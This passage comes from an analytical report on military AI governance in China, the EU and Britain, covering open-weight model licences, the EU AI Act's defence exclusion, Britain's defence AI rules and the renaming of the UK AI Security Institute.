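DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, contained a similar ban. A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. A PLA unit that built on R1 would therefore not have breached the licence. The change may have had nothing to do with the army, since a permissive licence also attracts businesses. In any case, a Chinese developer would struggle to refuse the state, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017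 obliges organisations to support intelligence work.

Chinese censorship may give the PLA its own reason to modify these models. An officer who wants to predict unrest needs a model that discusses protests frankly, but the regulator wants public versions to avoid much of that subject. Retraining would be the obvious way to remove this restriction, though it is only an inference that PLA engineers have done so.

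Open weights also have drawbacks for the user. An army that downloads a model has to test, secure and update it without the developer's help. Britain's AISI found that open Chinese models were some months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so a force that relied on them would give up some capability for independence. Removing the supplier does not by itself help an operator notice that a model is failing.

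### Controllability and the Party's command

Chinese military writers worry about unreliable AI much as American ones do. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers doubted that the PLA had good enough data, networks and testing, and worried about systems whose decisions nobody could explain. Journal articles are weaker evidence of policy than orders or budgets, but these writers had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own forces.

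China's diplomats have taken a narrower position. In 2022 they said at UN talks that an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five features: it is lethal, it works without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to exceed what people expected of it. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, so a drone that chose its own human targets would not count as long as someone could call it back.

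In China, human control of weapons also has a political meaning. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun, and the Party's constitution still requires its "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. A weapon that acted on its own would therefore be outside the Party's control as well as its operator's.

The effect on what the PLA buys is harder to determine. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI advice as a way to make up for officers whose decisions it does not trust. The leadership may also like AI because it would let headquarters watch and direct those officers more closely. But the leadership could just as easily fear AI, because an officer who follows a model's advice is obeying something the Party has not vetted. The procurement records are compatible with either interpretation.

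### The EU's exclusion of military AI

The European Union has the most comprehensive law on public AI of the three. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Article 2(3) as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity" that does the work, so it covers contractors as well as ministries. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, says the Act excludes defence entirely, which is right about military use, but the word "exclusively"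 keeps many products within the law. A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must follow the Act, although the army's use remains exempt.

The legislators explained in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act's preamble why the law exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. On defence, they cited the EU treaties, which leave defence policy largely to the member states, and public international law, which they considered a better framework for rules on lethal force. On national security, they cited the treaty provision that makes it each member state's sole responsibility. These arguments are about who should regulate, and they do not imply that military AI is safe or needs no rules. But there is no international treaty on military AI, and national governments would be regulating themselves.

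Critics say the exclusion is too broad and too vague. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military AI, and member governments later had defence and national security added. The civil society group ECNL (2022) analysed a draft and noted that the EU treaties seem to distinguish "military" from "defence" matters without explaining the difference.

According to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the law site Verfassungsblog, the AI Act's national security exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a government ordered telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk for national security, because the order governed what private companies did. By that reasoning, EU law may still apply to a contractor that builds a surveillance system for a spy agency, whatever the Act says, and the court could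 one day narrow the exclusion.

The article also argues that national security is hard to separate from public security, to which the Act does apply. For example, the Act largely forbids police to use real-time facial recognition on a crowd at a demonstration, with exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat. But if the domestic intelligence service uses the same software there and calls the purpose national security, the Act doesn't apply, and protesters depend on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. *Cop out*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, extends the criticism to the Act's exemptions for police and border authorities, which make its rules on public security less strict than they look.

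The EU has no army, so it seeks little military AI for itself. It does fund weapons research, but the law that set up the European Defence Fund in 2021 bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people. Member states can still build such weapons with their own money. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a non-binding white paper from a European Defence Agency working group, surveys civilian work on AI standards.

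### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators and on AISI, which tests models by agreement with their developers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that failures of autonomous AI could become far more serious, and the government said it was examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

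Britain's armed forces want the newest models quickly. Their head, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said in June 2026 that the country must exploit new models "every six months or quicker" and that "If we don't, we'll lose." He praised Claude's part in American planning for the war in Iran. In the same speech he expressed some caution, admitting that "AI doomsters" had perhaps swayed him (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026).

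British forces work under detailed rules set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The rules require "meaningful human control" and AI that is reliable, robust and secure, much as the White House does in NSPM-11. They go further than NSPM-11 in requiring consideration of people outside the forces. A project team must identify everyone its system affects, including civilians and the targets of an attack, and assess the effect on each group. It should consider factors such as freedom from repression and freedom of expression.

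The British ministry bans no use of AI by name. It says compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and expects that designers could make almost any concept acceptable. Anthropic, by contrast, prohibited two uses. The British approach would subject mass profiling to a risk assessment that might stop it, whereas Anthropic's policy ruled it out from the start.

The level of risk determines who gives approval. A defence organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to senior committees, and severe and critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. But the rating is for the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For example, if targeting software would be a severe risk without an officer to check its choices but a moderate one with that check, the organisation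 can approve it itself. If officers then spend only 20 seconds looking at each target, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, the rating was too low and someone more senior should have made the decision.

The British rules require staff to safely halt the use of any system that causes severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk until they can manage the risk. The American directive has a waiver for urgent military need, while the British rules allow "tailoring" when a project can't comply, provided the team assesses and manages the added risk.

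Frontier models will need a lot of tailoring. The ministry wants teams to record where data came from, keep separate data for independent checks, and retest old and new behaviour after every update. A British officer cannot do all of this for a model that an American company trained on undisclosed data. A senior official must also be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. If the forces change models every six months, that official will have to repeat the check at least that often. The ministry itself calls the rules an "aiming point", so they are better evidence of its aims than of its current practice.

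The ministry is also buying AI for targeting. In January 2026 it named 26 companies to develop decision support for Asgard, a programme for finding and striking targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The ministry says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". Critics such as the campaign group Drone Wars UK fear that faster targeting will kill more civilians even with a person involved.

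The ministry can change the defence rules because they are policy, but Britain's intelligence agencies are bound by a statute that addresses part of the surveillance problem. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires MI5, MI6 and GCHQ to get a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, before they keep and examine bulk personal data, even if they bought it. An agency would therefore need outside approval to profile a city from purchased phone locations. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, such as public records, but phone location data should not qualify.

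Britain's main worry about its AI suppliers is that they are foreign. Two days after the defence chief's speech, the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street lobbied for an exemption. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch" and calls for mandatory testing.

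In December the government gave the British company Arondite £3.1 million to build software that lets the ministry switch between suppliers' models without replacing the systems underneath, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Being able to switch would weaken any one developer's power to insist on its limits, although the stated aim is to make military technology more adaptable and less reliant on a few providers. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes the system as open and modular.

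### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other government projects were addressing. He also set up a team on criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

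The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned". Other critics saw a move from safety to national security. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, answered that its focus had been on security from the start.

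Hogarth's answer is fair about the institute's main work. Kyle kept dangers "from the models themselves" in its remit, and its later tests of hacking models with the safeguards off are as thorough as any that a government has published. But the critics were right that bias had been left out. Biased software mostly harms the people it judges, such as a benefits claimant wrongly flagged for fraud, and their complaints seldom count as a security risk. The institute now also works closely with the defence ministry's scientists. This helps it understand weapons, but it also makes its independence from the ministry, one of AI's largest prospective users, more important.

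### How general the pattern is

| | Asks of public models | Seeks for its own forces | What governs the forces' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Political controls, testing and registration | Decision support, surveillance and cyber tools, some on open models | Military regulations, largely unpublished |
| European Union | Risk duties for powerful models, bans on some uses | No forces of its own; human control in weapons it funds | National and international law |
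| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | New models at least every six months, under human control | Ministry policy and general law |

Rules for public AI commonly stop short of the armed forces, which then work largely under rules that their own side of government writes. The EU exempts them expressly, and China apparently does so by limiting its rules to public services. Britain and the United States have no general AI law to exempt them from. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which the EU, Britain and the United States all signed, leaves out national defence and lets countries exclude national security. South Korea's AI law exempts systems used solely for defence or national security.

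Too few conflicts between governments and AI developers are known, and there are too many reasons to keep them quiet, to say how often they occur or to conclude that open conflict is rare. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls the supply chain risk designation unprecedented against an American company, but that concerns one legal instrument in one country. A Chinese company that refused the PLA would probably not announce it. European governments have fewer frontier developers at home to quarrel with. In any country, a successful threat against a developer may never become public.

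The form of government affects whose control the state seeks, but less than one might expect. It shapes the rules for the public, since only China requires chatbots to support the ruling party's values. It also determines whom the armed forces answer to, which is ministers responsible to Parliament in Britain and the Party in China, where no independent court or opposition can object.

The requests for military AI look much more alike. American, British and Chinese forces all want faster targeting and better advice, and all say that people should stay in control. The forces' relations with suppliers seem to depend more on who makes the models. The Pentagon had a domestic company it could threaten, Britain has to worry about another government's export orders, and PLA units can download what they need. A democracy with good open models could also use them to avoid its developers' terms, and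 the Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection suggest that the United States already has that option.
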